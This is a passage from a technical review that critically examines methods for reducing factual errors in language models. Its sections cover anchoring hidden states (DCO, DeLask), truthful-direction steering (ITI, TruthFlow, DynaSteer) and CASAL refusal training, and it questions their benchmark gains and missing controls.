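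4. It compares each head with the others in the layer. With μ for the mean ratio and σ for the standard deviation, the head's z-score is:

   z = (ρ − μ) / σ

5. A gate turns the z-score into the share of the orthogonal part that the head keeps. The threshold τ sets how unusual a head may be, and β sets how steeply the gate closes:

   λ = 1 / (1 + exp(β(z − τ)))

6. It adds up the parallel parts and the shrunken orthogonal parts, λ × orthogonal part, and the layer continues as usual.

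Suppose a layer had only four heads, with a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 5:

| Head | Cosine with the anchor | Ratio ρ | z-score | Orthogonal part kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.866 | −1.38 | 100% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.917 | −0.36 | 99.9% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.954 | 0.40 | 95% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1.34 | 15% |

Head D's output is entirely orthogonal, so it loses about 85% of its contribution. Head A loses nothing, although its orthogonal part is 87% as long as its whole output. DCO therefore mostly suppresses the heads that stand out from the rest of their layer, rather than pulling the whole state towards the anchor.

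The ratio also ignores the sign of the cosine. A head with a cosine of −0.5 has the same ratio as head A, even though part of its output points in the opposite direction to the anchor. Zhao and colleagues describe a low ratio as a sign that a head reinforces the existing context, but a head that erases part of that context can have an equally low ratio.

DCO acts only on attention heads. If an MLP writes a wrong fact into the residual stream, DCO does not remove it, and the wrong fact is part of the anchor at the next layer.

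### New information is mostly orthogonal

The main objection to DCO is that useful updates are usually orthogonal too. The parallel part of an update can only lengthen, shorten or reverse the existing state. The model rescales the final state before scoring the next word, so changing its length in the last layer can't change which word scores highest. In earlier layers, a change in length affects only how much the existing direction counts relative to later updates. Any new direction, including the one that puts "Paris" ahead, has to come from the orthogonal parts of the updates.

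High dimensions make the problem worse. Llama 3 8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which gives a ratio of 0.9999. Training shapes the outputs of real heads, so they aren't random, but an update has to be strongly aligned with the anchor before the ratio falls much, since it is still 0.95 at a cosine of 0.3.

A newly recalled fact may well look like noise by this measure. Suppose a head retrieves the capital of France at "is", where the state has no component in the direction for "Paris". The head's output is then orthogonal to the anchor. If the output is half as long as the state, adding it raises the state's cosine with the "Paris" direction from 0 to 0.45, so a later head that repeats "Paris" looks well aligned. DCO would most heavily penalise the head that first supplies the answer. It would treat "Lyon"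 the same way, because the geometry doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

"Context anchor" is also a misleading name, because the residual stream contains facts from the model's memory as well as information from the prompt. If earlier layers have already recalled "Paris", a head that copies "Lyon" from the passage may be the one that stands out. DCO would then favour memory over the prompt, which is the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues intend.

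Oh, Cho and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Revisiting Residual Connections*. They add only the orthogonal part of each layer's update, which they regard as the new information, and discard the parallel part. On ImageNet-1k, a standard image classification test, this raised the accuracy of a mid-sized vision transformer from 71.1% to 75.5%. Gains in the older ResNet design were small, and a few scores fell slightly.

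These image models were trained from the start with orthogonal updates, so the result doesn't show what individual heads in Llama 3 contribute. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that orthogonal updates are generally noise. In a smaller vision transformer with ordinary updates, layer outputs also became less aligned with the incoming state during training, and often pointed partly against it by the end.

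Zhao and colleagues accept a version of the objection for the early layers, which they leave alone because those layers need highly orthogonal updates to process syntax. They don't explain why retrieving a fact in a later layer would need such updates less.

### What the z-score rescues

The z-score keeps the gate from suppressing orthogonal updates when they are common. If nearly every head in a layer has a ratio close to 1, being orthogonal isn't unusual and the gate stays mostly open. A fixed cut-off, such as 0.95, might remove most of what attention contributes in that layer.

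The protection can be so strong that DCO does very little. If heads had random directions, their ratios would cluster just below the maximum of 1, and the few outliers would be heads that align with the anchor. A fully orthogonal head would then have a z-score of only about 0.7 and, with the example's settings, would keep about 81% of its output. The paper's diagram shows the opposite pattern, with most heads well aligned and a few "hallucinating" ones in a highly orthogonal tail. But the diagram is a schematic, and the paper gives no measured ratios from Llama 3 to support it.

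The z-score also discards the size of the differences between heads, so the gate can reduce a head's output as much for a tiny difference as for a large one. If the four cosines in the example were ten times smaller (0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0), all four ratios would be above 0.998, but head D would still keep only about 14% of its output.

Comparing heads, as DCO does, doesn't show what an unusual head contributes. A head that does something few others do, such as one of Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads, could easily be an outlier, whether it copies the right answer or introduces an error.

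### Gains in following the prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. The first group of tests depends on text in the prompt:

| Test | 8B, greedy → DCO | 70B, greedy → DCO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompts with every instruction followed | 70.24% → 74.68% | 77.45% → 85.77% |
| IFEval, individual instructions followed | 78.30% → 81.41% | 84.41% → 90.29% |
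| Natural Questions with a retrieved passage | 69.68% → 74.95% | 71.07% → 79.51% |
| NQ-Swap | 60.62% → 62.96% | 76.11% → 75.33% |
| MemoTrap | 65.86% → 67.06% | 68.47% → 69.17% |
| XSum, factual consistency (FactKB) | 47.61 → 56.70 | 61.32 → 60.87 |
| XSum, overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-L) | 19.90 → 20.39 | 22.41 → 22.40 |
| MuSiQue with passages | 58.83% → 58.26% | 68.56% → 67.89% |
| MuSiQue with passages and step-by-step reasoning | 69.84% → 69.01% | 74.43% → 74.27% |

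The 70B model gained 8.3 points on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. It followed every instruction in 45 more of the 541 prompts. This gain is too large to be sampling noise, but a response can follow all these instructions and still contain false statements.

The gain on Natural Questions is more relevant. With DCO, the 70B model's accuracy rose by 8.4 points when questions came with a retrieved passage, which usually contains the right answer. If DCO had made the model rely more on the passage and less on its memory, its score should also have risen on NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts the facts. That score fell by 0.8 points. The larger model's gain therefore seems limited to passages that agree with the facts.

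Alternatively, the model may have followed the requested answer format more closely. Zhao and colleagues report exact match for NQ-Swap, and if they scored Natural Questions the same way, a model that stopped adding unnecessary words could score higher without knowing more or reading better. The jump on IFEval makes this plausible, though the slight losses on MuSiQue count against it. MuSiQue asks questions that require several facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Checking whether the extra correct answers differ in content or only in wording would help settle this.

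Two other methods made the models follow altered passages more consistently than DCO did. On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and amplifies the difference, scored 74.21% with the 8B model and 84.70% with the 70B model. DeCoRe, which contrasts the normal model with a copy whose retrieval heads are switched off, scored 64.43% and 79.06%. However, a higher score on this test means more false statements about the world. Despite its name, *Resonant Context Anchoring* (2026) strengthens signals from the prompt instead of damping departures from an anchor. It reports gains in faithfulness and fluency.

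The paper's worked example has the same limitation. The prompt describes a fictional company, Banana Inc., launching a "QuantumPhone". The model changed these names to Apple and the iPhone 15 with greedy decoding but kept them with DCO. The DCO output is more faithful to the prompt, but the example can't show an improvement in factual accuracy because the story is invented. Zhao and colleagues attribute the changed names to heads that retrieved "Apple" and whose outputs were orthogonal to the anchor, but they again don't report those heads' ratios.

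### Gains in recall

The remaining tests gave the model no passage, so the answer had to come from memory:

| Test | 8B, greedy → DCO | 70B, greedy → DCO |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.04% → 30.92% | 40.08% → 43.62% |
| TruthfulQA, best answer ranked first (MC1) | 39.41% → 40.39% | 49.57% → 48.23% |
| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers (MC2) | 55.69% → 58.68% | 70.60% → 69.56% |
| MuSiQue | 7.41% → 7.41% | 11.79% → 11.96% |
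| MuSiQue with step-by-step reasoning | 14.61% → 14.56% | 20.15% → 21.14% |

The best evidence that DCO improves recall is the 70B model's 3.5-point gain on Natural Questions. The model's TriviaQA score also rose, from 74.77% to 76.12%. DCO scored higher than every other method tested on both benchmarks. These gains are much smaller than the 8.4 points DCO gained on Natural Questions with a passage supplied, and the same doubts about answer format apply.

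TruthfulQA is multiple choice here, so answer format can't explain the changes. DCO improved the 8B model and made the 70B model slightly worse, including on a third scoring method. The differences are small. On MC1, the 8B model answered 8 more of the 817 questions correctly and the 70B model answered 11 fewer. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds a fixed truthful direction, did better in the 8B model, scoring 43.70%. In the 70B model, contrastive decoding, which compares a large model's word scores with a smaller one's, reached 57.77%.

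Those methods lowered scores on other tests. ITI cut the 8B model's TriviaQA score from 56.58% to 48.41%, and contrastive decoding cut the 70B model's score from 40.08% to 36.23% on Natural Questions without a passage. DCO's advantage is that it did little damage in any test, but a method that changes very little would also do little damage.

Zhao and colleagues argue that DCO helps with multi-step reasoning by stopping small deviations from building up. Their only evidence is that the larger model, without the passages, answered about 24 more of MuSiQue's 2,417 questions correctly with DCO. The 8B model showed no such gain, and neither model gained when it had the passages. If deviations built up over the steps, DCO should have helped in those cases too.

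### Was the anchor responsible?

Zhao and colleagues didn't run a random-damping control, which would shrink the orthogonal parts of randomly chosen heads by the same total amount. If that raised the IFEval score equally, the choice of heads wouldn't matter. They also didn't run the useful control of shrinking the most aligned heads while leaving the orthogonal ones alone. They didn't remove DCO's components one at a time either, so it isn't clear whether the anchor, the z-score or the reduction in attention output produced the gains.

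DCO's settings also varied by task. Zhao and colleagues tightened the constraint for NQ-Swap so that the model would rely more on the passage, and loosened it for MuSiQue because a model that combines several facts must be able to add new information. In loosening it, they nearly conceded the objection, since this means that orthogonal updates sometimes produce the right answer.

It also leaves the practical problem of knowing in advance whether a question needs the passage, memory or several steps, since users' questions aren't labelled that way. The paper doesn't give its thresholds or steepness values, or explain how the researchers chose them. If they chose them by looking at the test scores, that choice would account for part of the gains. A fairer test would choose one setting using separate data and keep it for every benchmark.

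### Blending a layer with the one before it

DeLask (Decoder Layer Skipping) uses the previous layer's state as the anchor. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) first removed layers from Llama 3 8B, from the middle upwards. The model did better on TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K without some of the deeper layers. They concluded that errors tend to originate in the deeper layers.

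That conclusion is too strong, because of about sixteen layers, a few will probably raise the score by chance when removed. A layer can also make some answers worse and others better, and it might be harmful on one benchmark but useful on another. Removing the final layer clearly hurt the model, and Li and colleagues say this is because the output step was trained on that layer's states.

To find suspect layers during generation, DeLask applies the logit lens at each layer j to get the probabilities p(j) of every possible next word. It then compares the latest change in those probabilities with the one before:

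Δ(j) = p(j) − p(j−1)

driftance = cosine similarity of Δ(j) and Δ(j−1)

A negative value means that the layer partly reverses the previous one. For example, suppose the probabilities at three successive layers are:

| Layer | Canberra | Sydney | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 19 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 35% | 45% | 20% |

If "other words" is a single word, the driftance at layer 20 is −0.5. That is below the best-performing threshold of −0.15, so DeLask blends the layer's output with its input:

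new h(j) = α × h(j) + (1 − α) × h(j−1)

Because h(j) is h(j−1) plus the displacement, this is the same as multiplying the displacement by α. That might help here, since layer 20 puts "Sydney" ahead. But if the two cities were swapped in the table, layer 20 would be correcting an error. The driftance would still be −0.5, and DeLask would weaken the correction just as much.

Some reversal is normal. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in Llama 3 tended to add partly opposing vectors on ordinary text. This is a reason to doubt that a reversal marks a hallucination, though their figures can't be compared directly with driftance because they measured hidden-state updates instead of word probabilities.

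The formula for α is supposed to weaken the worst layers most:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × driftance))

At the best value of β, 0.01, this barely happens. A driftance of −1 gives an α of 0.4975, and a driftance of −0.15 gives 0.4996. In practice, DeLask halves the update of any layer below the threshold. (The paper also describes a larger α as relying more on the earlier layer, but in its own formula a larger α relies more on the current one.)

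Li and colleagues compared DeLask with regular decoding on two models:

| Test | Llama 3 8B, regular → DeLask | Llama 2 7B, regular → DeLask |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 39.72% → 41.74% | 33.51% → 35.02% |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 57.10% → 58.76% | 51.12% → 52.27% |
| FACTOR, news | 67.47% → 68.56% | 64.82% → 65.95% |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.77% → 58.71% | 55.77% → 57.85% |
| TriviaQA | 71.61% → 72.65% | 63.34% → 64.32% |
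| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 67.40% → 68.05% | 62.55% → 63.76% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 65.25% → 65.43% | 45.54% → 45.47% |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.33% → 54.10% | 45.98% → 46.24% |
| GSM8K | 54.89% → 55.42% | 14.70% → 15.04% |

Seventeen of the eighteen scores rose, which is some evidence of a real effect, but each gain is small, at about 2 points or less. On GSM8K, Llama 3 solved only 7 more problems out of 1,319 with DeLask. The main TruthfulQA scores for Llama 3 are the best from the paper's search over thresholds and β values on that same benchmark, so they probably overstate how well DeLask would do on new questions.

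The search over β raises a more serious doubt. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 changes α by at most 0.23 percentage points, so the two versions should behave almost identically. Yet the MC2 score fell from 58.76% to 56.62%, below regular decoding. This drop is larger than the gain the paper reports. Multiple-choice scoring doesn't normally involve random sampling, so a drop this large is hard to explain. Until someone reproduces the results, gains of 1 or 2 points are weak evidence.

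The choice of starting layer mattered much more. Li and colleagues let DeLask act from different layers upwards in Llama 3 8B:

| First layer DeLask could act on | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Regular decoding | 71.61% | 54.89% |
| 4 | 63.76% | 37.24% |
| 8 | 68.43% | 45.31% |
| 12 | 70.58% | 53.14% |
| 16 | 72.65% | 55.42% |
| 20 | 71.52% | 54.72% |
| 24 | 71.37% | 55.02% |

Starting the edits at layer 4 lowered scores by nearly 8 points on TriviaQA and almost 18 on GSM8K. Geva and colleagues found that early layers add much of the information a model retrieves about a subject, so halving their updates could plausibly remove facts. Starting at layer 20 instead of 16 eliminated the gain on TriviaQA. If the difference isn't noise, the gain came from editing layers 16 to 19, not the deepest layers, to which the paper attributes hallucinations.

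DeLask also lacks a control that halves the updates of the same number of upper layers, chosen at random. This control would show whether driftance identifies harmful layers or whether slightly weakening upper layers helps in general.

### Training a model without a last-layer jump

Training could in principle avoid the problem of editing a finished model, because the model can learn to work with steadier states. Shibata and colleagues tried this with their penalty on changes of direction:

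loss = prediction loss + λ × weighted sum of the changes at every layer

Penalising only the last layer moved the jump to the layer before it, so the penalty covered other layers too. The change at the last layer of the 3.4-billion-parameter model, measured as half the cosine disagreement, fell from 0.0758 to 0.0018.

They assume the jump is undesirable, but their own measurements show it growing during training. They define the last layer's jump rate as 100 times the amount by which its change to the hidden state exceeds the previous layer's. In Pythia 12B, the rate was 1.1 a fifth of the way through training and 10.0 at the end. In OLMo 7B, it rose from 4.9 to 10.3. Models normally get better at predicting text as they train, so a large jump alone isn't a sign of a bad model.

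Benchmark scores improved slightly at every model size, but a smaller jump didn't always mean a higher score. In the 170-million-parameter model, ordinary training gave an average score of 47.5 and a jump rate of 7.2. Penalising all layers equally reduced the jump rate to 0.84 and raised the average to 48.3. Putting more weight on late layers removed the jump completely, but the average was only 48.0. The best versions averaged 48.5.

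None of the nine benchmark tasks measured factual errors in generated text. The closest were two sets of science questions. With the penalty, the 3.4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 75.6% to 77.9% on one set and fell from 93.4% to 93.0% on the other. Shibata and colleagues also trained this model to follow instructions and had GPT-4 grade its answers to three sets of prompts. The average grade rose from 4.28 to 4.67, but such grades reflect overall quality. To test whether the penalty makes a model more accurate, a study would have to compare models trained with and without it as they answer factual questions in their own words.

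### Anchors in image models

The evidence for anchoring is somewhat better in models that describe pictures, though the methods anchor attention or word scores instead of hidden states. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* that attention in the middle layers of the image model LLaVA-1.5 focused on the part of the picture relevant to the question. In later layers, it drifted back towards largely irrelevant regions that had drawn attention at the first layer.

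The CLVA (Cross-Layer Visual Anchors) method uses attention from the middle layers as an anchor. In later layers, it multiplies attention to relevant regions by 15 and cuts attention to irrelevant ones by 90%. On the object-recognition benchmark POPE, LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.0%. The share of captions that mentioned absent objects fell from 53% to 48%, and the captions covered more of the objects that were present.

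The CLVA paper also reports the kind of test that DCO lacks. On one part of POPE, the method raised accuracy from 86.8% to 88.3%. Reversing the anchors, which strengthened the irrelevant regions and weakened the relevant ones, lowered accuracy to 86.2%, so the direction of the edit mattered. For questions about a picture, the picture itself is a reliable reference, but a language model recalling a fact from memory has no such reference.

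In *LISA*, Guo, Man and colleagues (2026) scale attention differently at each layer, then blend the final layer's word scores with those from a layer they judge more stable. With greedy decoding, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned absent objects fell from 45.0% to 34.2%. On another benchmark, the share of real objects the captions mentioned also fell, from 48.9% to 47.2% with greedy decoding and from 50.7% to 45.6% with beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once. Some of the improvement may therefore come from captions that mention fewer objects.

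## Does pushing hidden states towards a truthful direction reduce errors?

Pushing hidden states in a "truthful" direction can reduce errors on the benchmark used to find the direction, but in several later tests it made models worse at ordinary factual questions. The original method applies the same push to every answer, while newer methods adjust it to the question or the current hidden state. The newer methods seem to do less damage, but there is little evidence that they correct ordinary factual errors. It is also unclear what the directions encode, because the true answers in a benchmark may share a cautious tone or style.

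### How Inference-Time Intervention works

Most of this work builds on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a method Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name. They suspected that models often have the right answer internally but fail to give it. On TruthfulQA, a probe's accuracy at recognising true answers in LLaMA-7B was about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy at writing them. That gap overstates how often the model has the right answer but fails to give it, because judging a finished answer is easier than producing one, and random guessing would give the probe 50% accuracy.

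ITI works as follows:

1. The researchers ran 5,918 pairs of TruthfulQA questions and answers, each labelled true or false, through the model. They saved every attention head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, they trained a probe on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.
3. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024.
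4. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average output for false answers from the average for true ones. This gave the truthful direction θ, scaled to a length of 1. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
5. As the model wrote an answer, they shifted each chosen head's output at every new token:

   new output = old output + α × σ × θ

The main comparison of directions used a strength α of 20, so each chosen head's activation shifted by 20 standard deviations. This is far outside its normal range in that direction.

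ITI applies the same push whatever the current hidden state is, even if the answer was already going to be true. The push can therefore be built into the model permanently as a constant added at each layer.

### What ITI achieved in 2023

Li, Patel and colleagues compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, tuning α separately for each one:

| Direction added | Truthful | Joint score | Cross-entropy on ordinary text |
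|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 30.5% | 2.16 |
| Random | 32.3% | 31.2% | 2.19 |
| The probe's own direction | 36.3% | 34.8% | 2.21 |
| True average minus false average (ITI) | 45.1% | 42.3% | 2.41 |

As in CoCoA's tests, the joint score is truthfulness multiplied by the share of informative answers. Dividing the score by truthfulness shows that this share fell only from about 97% to 94%, so extra refusals can explain at most a small part of the gain.

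Pushing along the random direction had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered. But it changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less than ITI did (a divergence of 0.02, compared with 0.27), so a random push that disturbed the predictions equally would be a stricter test. The direction the probe used to separate true from false answers also worked less well than the difference between the averages, so the best direction for detecting a property is evidently not always the best one for changing it.

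Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts text. The rise from 2.16 to 2.41 means the probability LLaMA-7B typically gave to the actual next token fell from about 11.5% to 9%.

Putting example questions and answers in the prompt is simpler than ITI and did better on the same benchmark. In a separate comparison that allowed each method to use 5% of the questions, prompting reached a joint score of 49.5% and ITI reached 43.5%. Using both gave 51.4%. ITI also raised the truthfulness of Vicuna, a chat model trained from LLaMA, from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the share of uninformative answers rose from about 7% to 16%.

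These models were weak by later standards, and ITI has worked less consistently on newer models. In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ITI on six chat models as a comparison for their own method. ITI lowered the joint TruthfulQA score of four models, including one version of Mistral 7B, which fell from 70.0% to 64.3%. It raised the score of Llama 3 8B by 1.4 points and Gemma 2 9B by 3.1 points.

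### The cost on other factual questions

If the direction encodes truth in general, it should also help on questions from other sources. Li, Patel and colleagues tested this by applying the TruthfulQA directions to Natural Questions and TriviaQA without adjusting them, and both scores rose. Two later studies that tested ITI on Llama 3 found the opposite:

| Model | Task | Natural Questions, without → with ITI | TriviaQA, without → with ITI |
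|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Prefer the true answer to a false one | 46.6% → 51.3% | 89.6% → 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Write an answer, judged by GPT-4 | 57.8% → 49.2% | 64.0% → 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Write an answer, exact match | 29.0% → 22.1% | 56.6% → 48.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | Write an answer, exact match | 40.1% → 38.6% | 74.8% → 73.5% |

The first row comes from the original ITI paper, the second from the TruthFlow paper, and the last two from Zhao and colleagues' tests of DCO. In the ITI paper's test, the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. ITI may have helped LLaMA-7B choose the answer that looked right without helping it generate the right answer itself. The models and settings also differed, so the task may not explain the whole reversal.

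The clearest evidence against a fixed direction is that ITI lowered the 8B model's TriviaQA score by 8 points in the DCO tests, while improving its multiple-choice TruthfulQA score. A direction that encoded only truth should not improve one score and lower the other so much. Changes in wording could lower an exact-match score, but GPT-4 also judged fewer of the steered answers to be true.

ITI also cut the 8B model's accuracy from 69.7% to 56.2% when Zhao and colleagues supplied a passage with each Natural Questions item, so that the model didn't have to rely on memory alone. A push this strong may disturb how the model answers questions in general. ITI did much less harm to the 70B model, but it didn't improve its performance on TruthfulQA either.

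A fixed push can correct one answer and spoil another. Suppose it adds 2 points to the score for a cautious reply. If a popular misconception had led that reply by 1 point, the push removes an error. But if "Canberra" had led by 1.5 points on a question about Australia's capital, the same push removes a right answer. Researchers promoting other methods also ran these tests, and a weaker push might have spoiled fewer answers, though it would probably have gained less on TruthfulQA too.

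### A different push for each question

TruthFlow replaces the single direction with one computed for each question. For the training questions, the researchers appended a correct answer and then an incorrect one, and averaged the hidden states over each answer's tokens. The correction for a question q is the difference:

d(q) = average state for the correct answer − average state for the incorrect answer

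A new question has no labelled answers, so TruthFlow has to predict this correction. It uses a flow model, a separate network trained to turn one vector into another in small steps, here from the hidden state at the question's last token to the correction. TruthFlow then keeps only the part of the prediction that lies along a few directions common to the training corrections, and adds it at one middle layer:

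new h = h + α × predicted d(q)

TruthFlow predicts a correction from the question, multiplies it by α and adds the result to the hidden state. If the state is (3, 1), the correction is (−1, 2) and α is 0.5, the new state is (2.5, 2). Another question might get the correction (1, 2), which would move the same state to (3.5, 2). TruthFlow calculates the correction once per question and adds it at every token, so it can't respond if the answer starts to go wrong halfway through.

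Wang, Cao and colleagues trained TruthFlow on half of TruthfulQA and tested it on the other 409 questions:

| Model | Truthful, no steering → TruthFlow | Joint score, no steering → TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4% → 59.4% | 44.6% → 54.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% → 58.7% | 52.8% → 54.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% → 64.8% | 48.0% → 61.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 75.3% → 78.5% | 74.4% → 76.8% |
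| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 71.4% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 74.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% → 76.5% | 58.3% → 73.4% |

The gains of 10 points or more are convincing, but with 409 questions the two smallest gains could easily be chance. It is less clear that tailoring the push to each question caused the gains. Without its final filtering step, TruthFlow raised Llama 3's truthfulness only from 52.3% to 53.6%. The filter keeps the same small set of directions for every question, so those shared directions may matter more than the tailoring. Applying the average correction to every question, with the same filter and layer, would test this.

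On other datasets, TruthFlow avoided ITI's losses but improved truthfulness only slightly. Llama 3's truthfulness rose from 57.8% to 58.0% on Natural Questions (about 8 of 3,610 answers), from 64.0% to 64.9% on TriviaQA, and from 36.7% to 36.8% on HaluEval. These results are better evidence that TruthFlow does little harm than that it corrects factual errors, although Wang, Cao and colleagues describe them as exceptional generalisation.

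TruthX, a related method from 2024, maps internal states into two learned spaces, one meant to capture truthfulness and the other meaning, and edits only the first. In the TruthFlow paper's tests on Llama 2 7B, TruthX raised the share of truthful answers from 49.4% to 56.2%, but the share of informative answers fell from 90.2% to 88.0%.

### Aiming for a set point

Another option is to set a target for how far along the truthful direction a state should be, and push only as much as needed to reach it. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) does this with a method from control theory, which is used to design systems such as thermostats and autopilots. This is closer to anchoring than ITI is, because it pulls a state back if it goes past the target.

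At each layer, they take the difference between the average states for desired and undesired examples. Let v be the direction of this difference, with length 1, and μ the length of the original difference. For a state h:

current strength = v · h

set point = λ × μ

gap = set point − current strength

The number λ sets how strongly the model should show the property. Because μ differs between layers, the set point does too. The simplest edit would close the whole gap at once by adding gap × v, but later layers may amplify or cancel the change. The researchers therefore approximate each layer as a linear function, which predicts how a small change to its input will alter its output. From these approximations they calculate a matrix K for each layer, and add:

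edit = gap × K v

K balances the remaining error against the size of the edits across all the layers, and a state already at the set point gets no push. Suppose the strength is 1.5 below the set point and the next layer would reduce this gap to 1.2 without an edit. An edit of size u leaves a gap of 1.2 − u. If the controller weights the squared gap and the squared edit equally, the best edit is 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.6. If it weights the squared edit three times as heavily as the squared gap, the best edit is 0.3, which leaves a gap of 0.9.

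*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) explains why simpler steering methods can miss their target. It treats several common methods as proportional controllers, which push the hidden state in proportion to the gap between it and the target. The push weakens as the gap narrows, so if the layers keep moving the state away from the target, some gap always remains. The paper's own controller also adjusts the push based on the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing.

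Skifstad and colleagues report better control of truthfulness, toxicity and refusals than earlier steering methods. But reaching the set point more precisely helps reduce factual errors only if the direction v encodes truth. If v partly encodes caution, the controller will partly be regulating how cautious the model is. The linear approximation is also built around the average path for the desired examples, so it may be less accurate for unusual questions.

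### Editing a line of reasoning

Longer answers give a method more chances to intervene. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) introduces DynaSteer, which can discard an uncertain sentence and have the model write it again with its hidden states pushed towards a truthful direction.

DynaSteer learns its directions from maths problems. At uncertain points in the model's working, it generates ten random continuations. It labels the state "truth" if all ten reach the right answer and "fallacy" if all ten fail, and discards mixed cases. It then groups the differences between truth and fallacy states into clusters, which may correspond to different kinds of reasoning, and finds a separate direction for each cluster.

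During generation, DynaSteer measures the average entropy of the word probabilities in each new sentence. If this is above the 80th percentile of the training data and the answer is still at an early stage, it deletes the sentence, edits the hidden state and continues from there. The strength of the push in each cluster's direction depends on how far the state falls short of a typical "truth" state:

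shortfall = (average position of "truth" states − current position) / standard deviation

strength = α × tanh(shortfall), or 0 if the shortfall is negative

The tanh function levels off at 1, so a state one standard deviation short gets 76% of the maximum push, and a state two standard deviations short gets 96%. Scaling the push this way addresses a problem with fixed directions. The researchers found that a simple difference between averages pushed correct reasoning about 39% as strongly as incorrect reasoning.

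With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.4% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 86.2% on another set of maths problems, MATH500. The gains were much larger on HotpotQA and 2WikiQA, whose questions require several facts:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.4% | 31.6% |
| ITI | 47.3% | 43.7% |
| ACT (several directions, varying strength) | 54.6% | 41.3% |
| DRESS (designed to change writing style) | 50.2% | 48.5% |
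| DynaSteer | 55.4% | 52.3% |

These are the largest gains on factual questions for any method in this group, but a change in answer format could explain much of them, as with DCO's gains. Every method raised scores by about 10 points or more, including one designed for style, while ITI barely changed the same model's scores on GSM8K and MATH500.

Rewriting a sentence also gives the model a second attempt, which might help even without steering. Rewriting the same sentences without steering would separate the two effects. DynaSteer's trigger will also miss confident, low-entropy mistakes like those Simhi and colleagues found. In a smaller model, steering every sentence worked about as well, so the trigger mainly saved computation there.

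The same paper tested TruthX and TruthFlow on that smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Both scored slightly lower than the unsteered model on all three sets of maths problems. On GSM8K, for example, TruthX scored 77.7% and TruthFlow 79.2%, compared with 79.6% without steering. A direction learned from short factual answers apparently doesn't improve reasoning in general.

### Training the push into the weights

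CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning) trains a model to produce the steered states on its own. It teaches the model to decline questions it can't answer, but doesn't correct its answers. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, first sample ten answers to each question. They count a question as known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and leave out the rest.

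They then average the hidden states at the last token of the question for each group, before the model has written any answer. The difference between the averages gives two opposite pushes:

target for an unknown question = h + α × (unknown average − known average)

target for a known question = h + α × (known average − unknown average)

Finally, they train part of one layer to bring its output close to these targets and put the trained weights back into the model. This moves the two groups of states further apart, which makes it easier for the model to answer known questions and decline unknown ones.

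The targets contain no information about which answer is correct. If the model has never learned that Canberra is Australia's capital, CASAL can at best replace "Sydney" with "I don't know". If the model usually answers "Canberra" but sometimes "Sydney", CASAL classes the question as known and trains the model to answer it. The training also leaves out questions the model answers correctly four to six times out of ten, where recall is unreliable and a correction might be most useful.

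CASAL reduced the rate at which the model attempted unknown questions by about 30% to 40%. An effective refusal method should leave known questions alone, and CASAL mostly did:

| Dataset | Known questions declined, before → after | Accuracy on known questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.9% → 7.3% | 95.8% → 95.3% |
| EntityQA | 8.9% → 6.8% | 88.6% → 89.9% |
| PopQA | 18.2% → 19.9% | 91.1% → 85.1% |

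CASAL lowered performance on known PopQA questions by 6 points, more than the reported margins of about 2 points, although Yang, Qiu and colleagues say it doesn't degrade performance on known questions. Once trained, though, CASAL needs no extra computation when the model runs.

### Truth, caution or benchmark style

CASAL's direction distinguishes known from unknown questions by design, but what ITI's direction encodes is less clear. Because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, its true answers often deny something. When asked what happens if you rub an old lamp, Llama 3 answered that a genie typically appears, but with TruthFlow it answered that nothing usually happens. For some questions, the benchmark's best answer is "I have no comment". A direction averaged from such answers could easily encode scepticism or caution along with truth.

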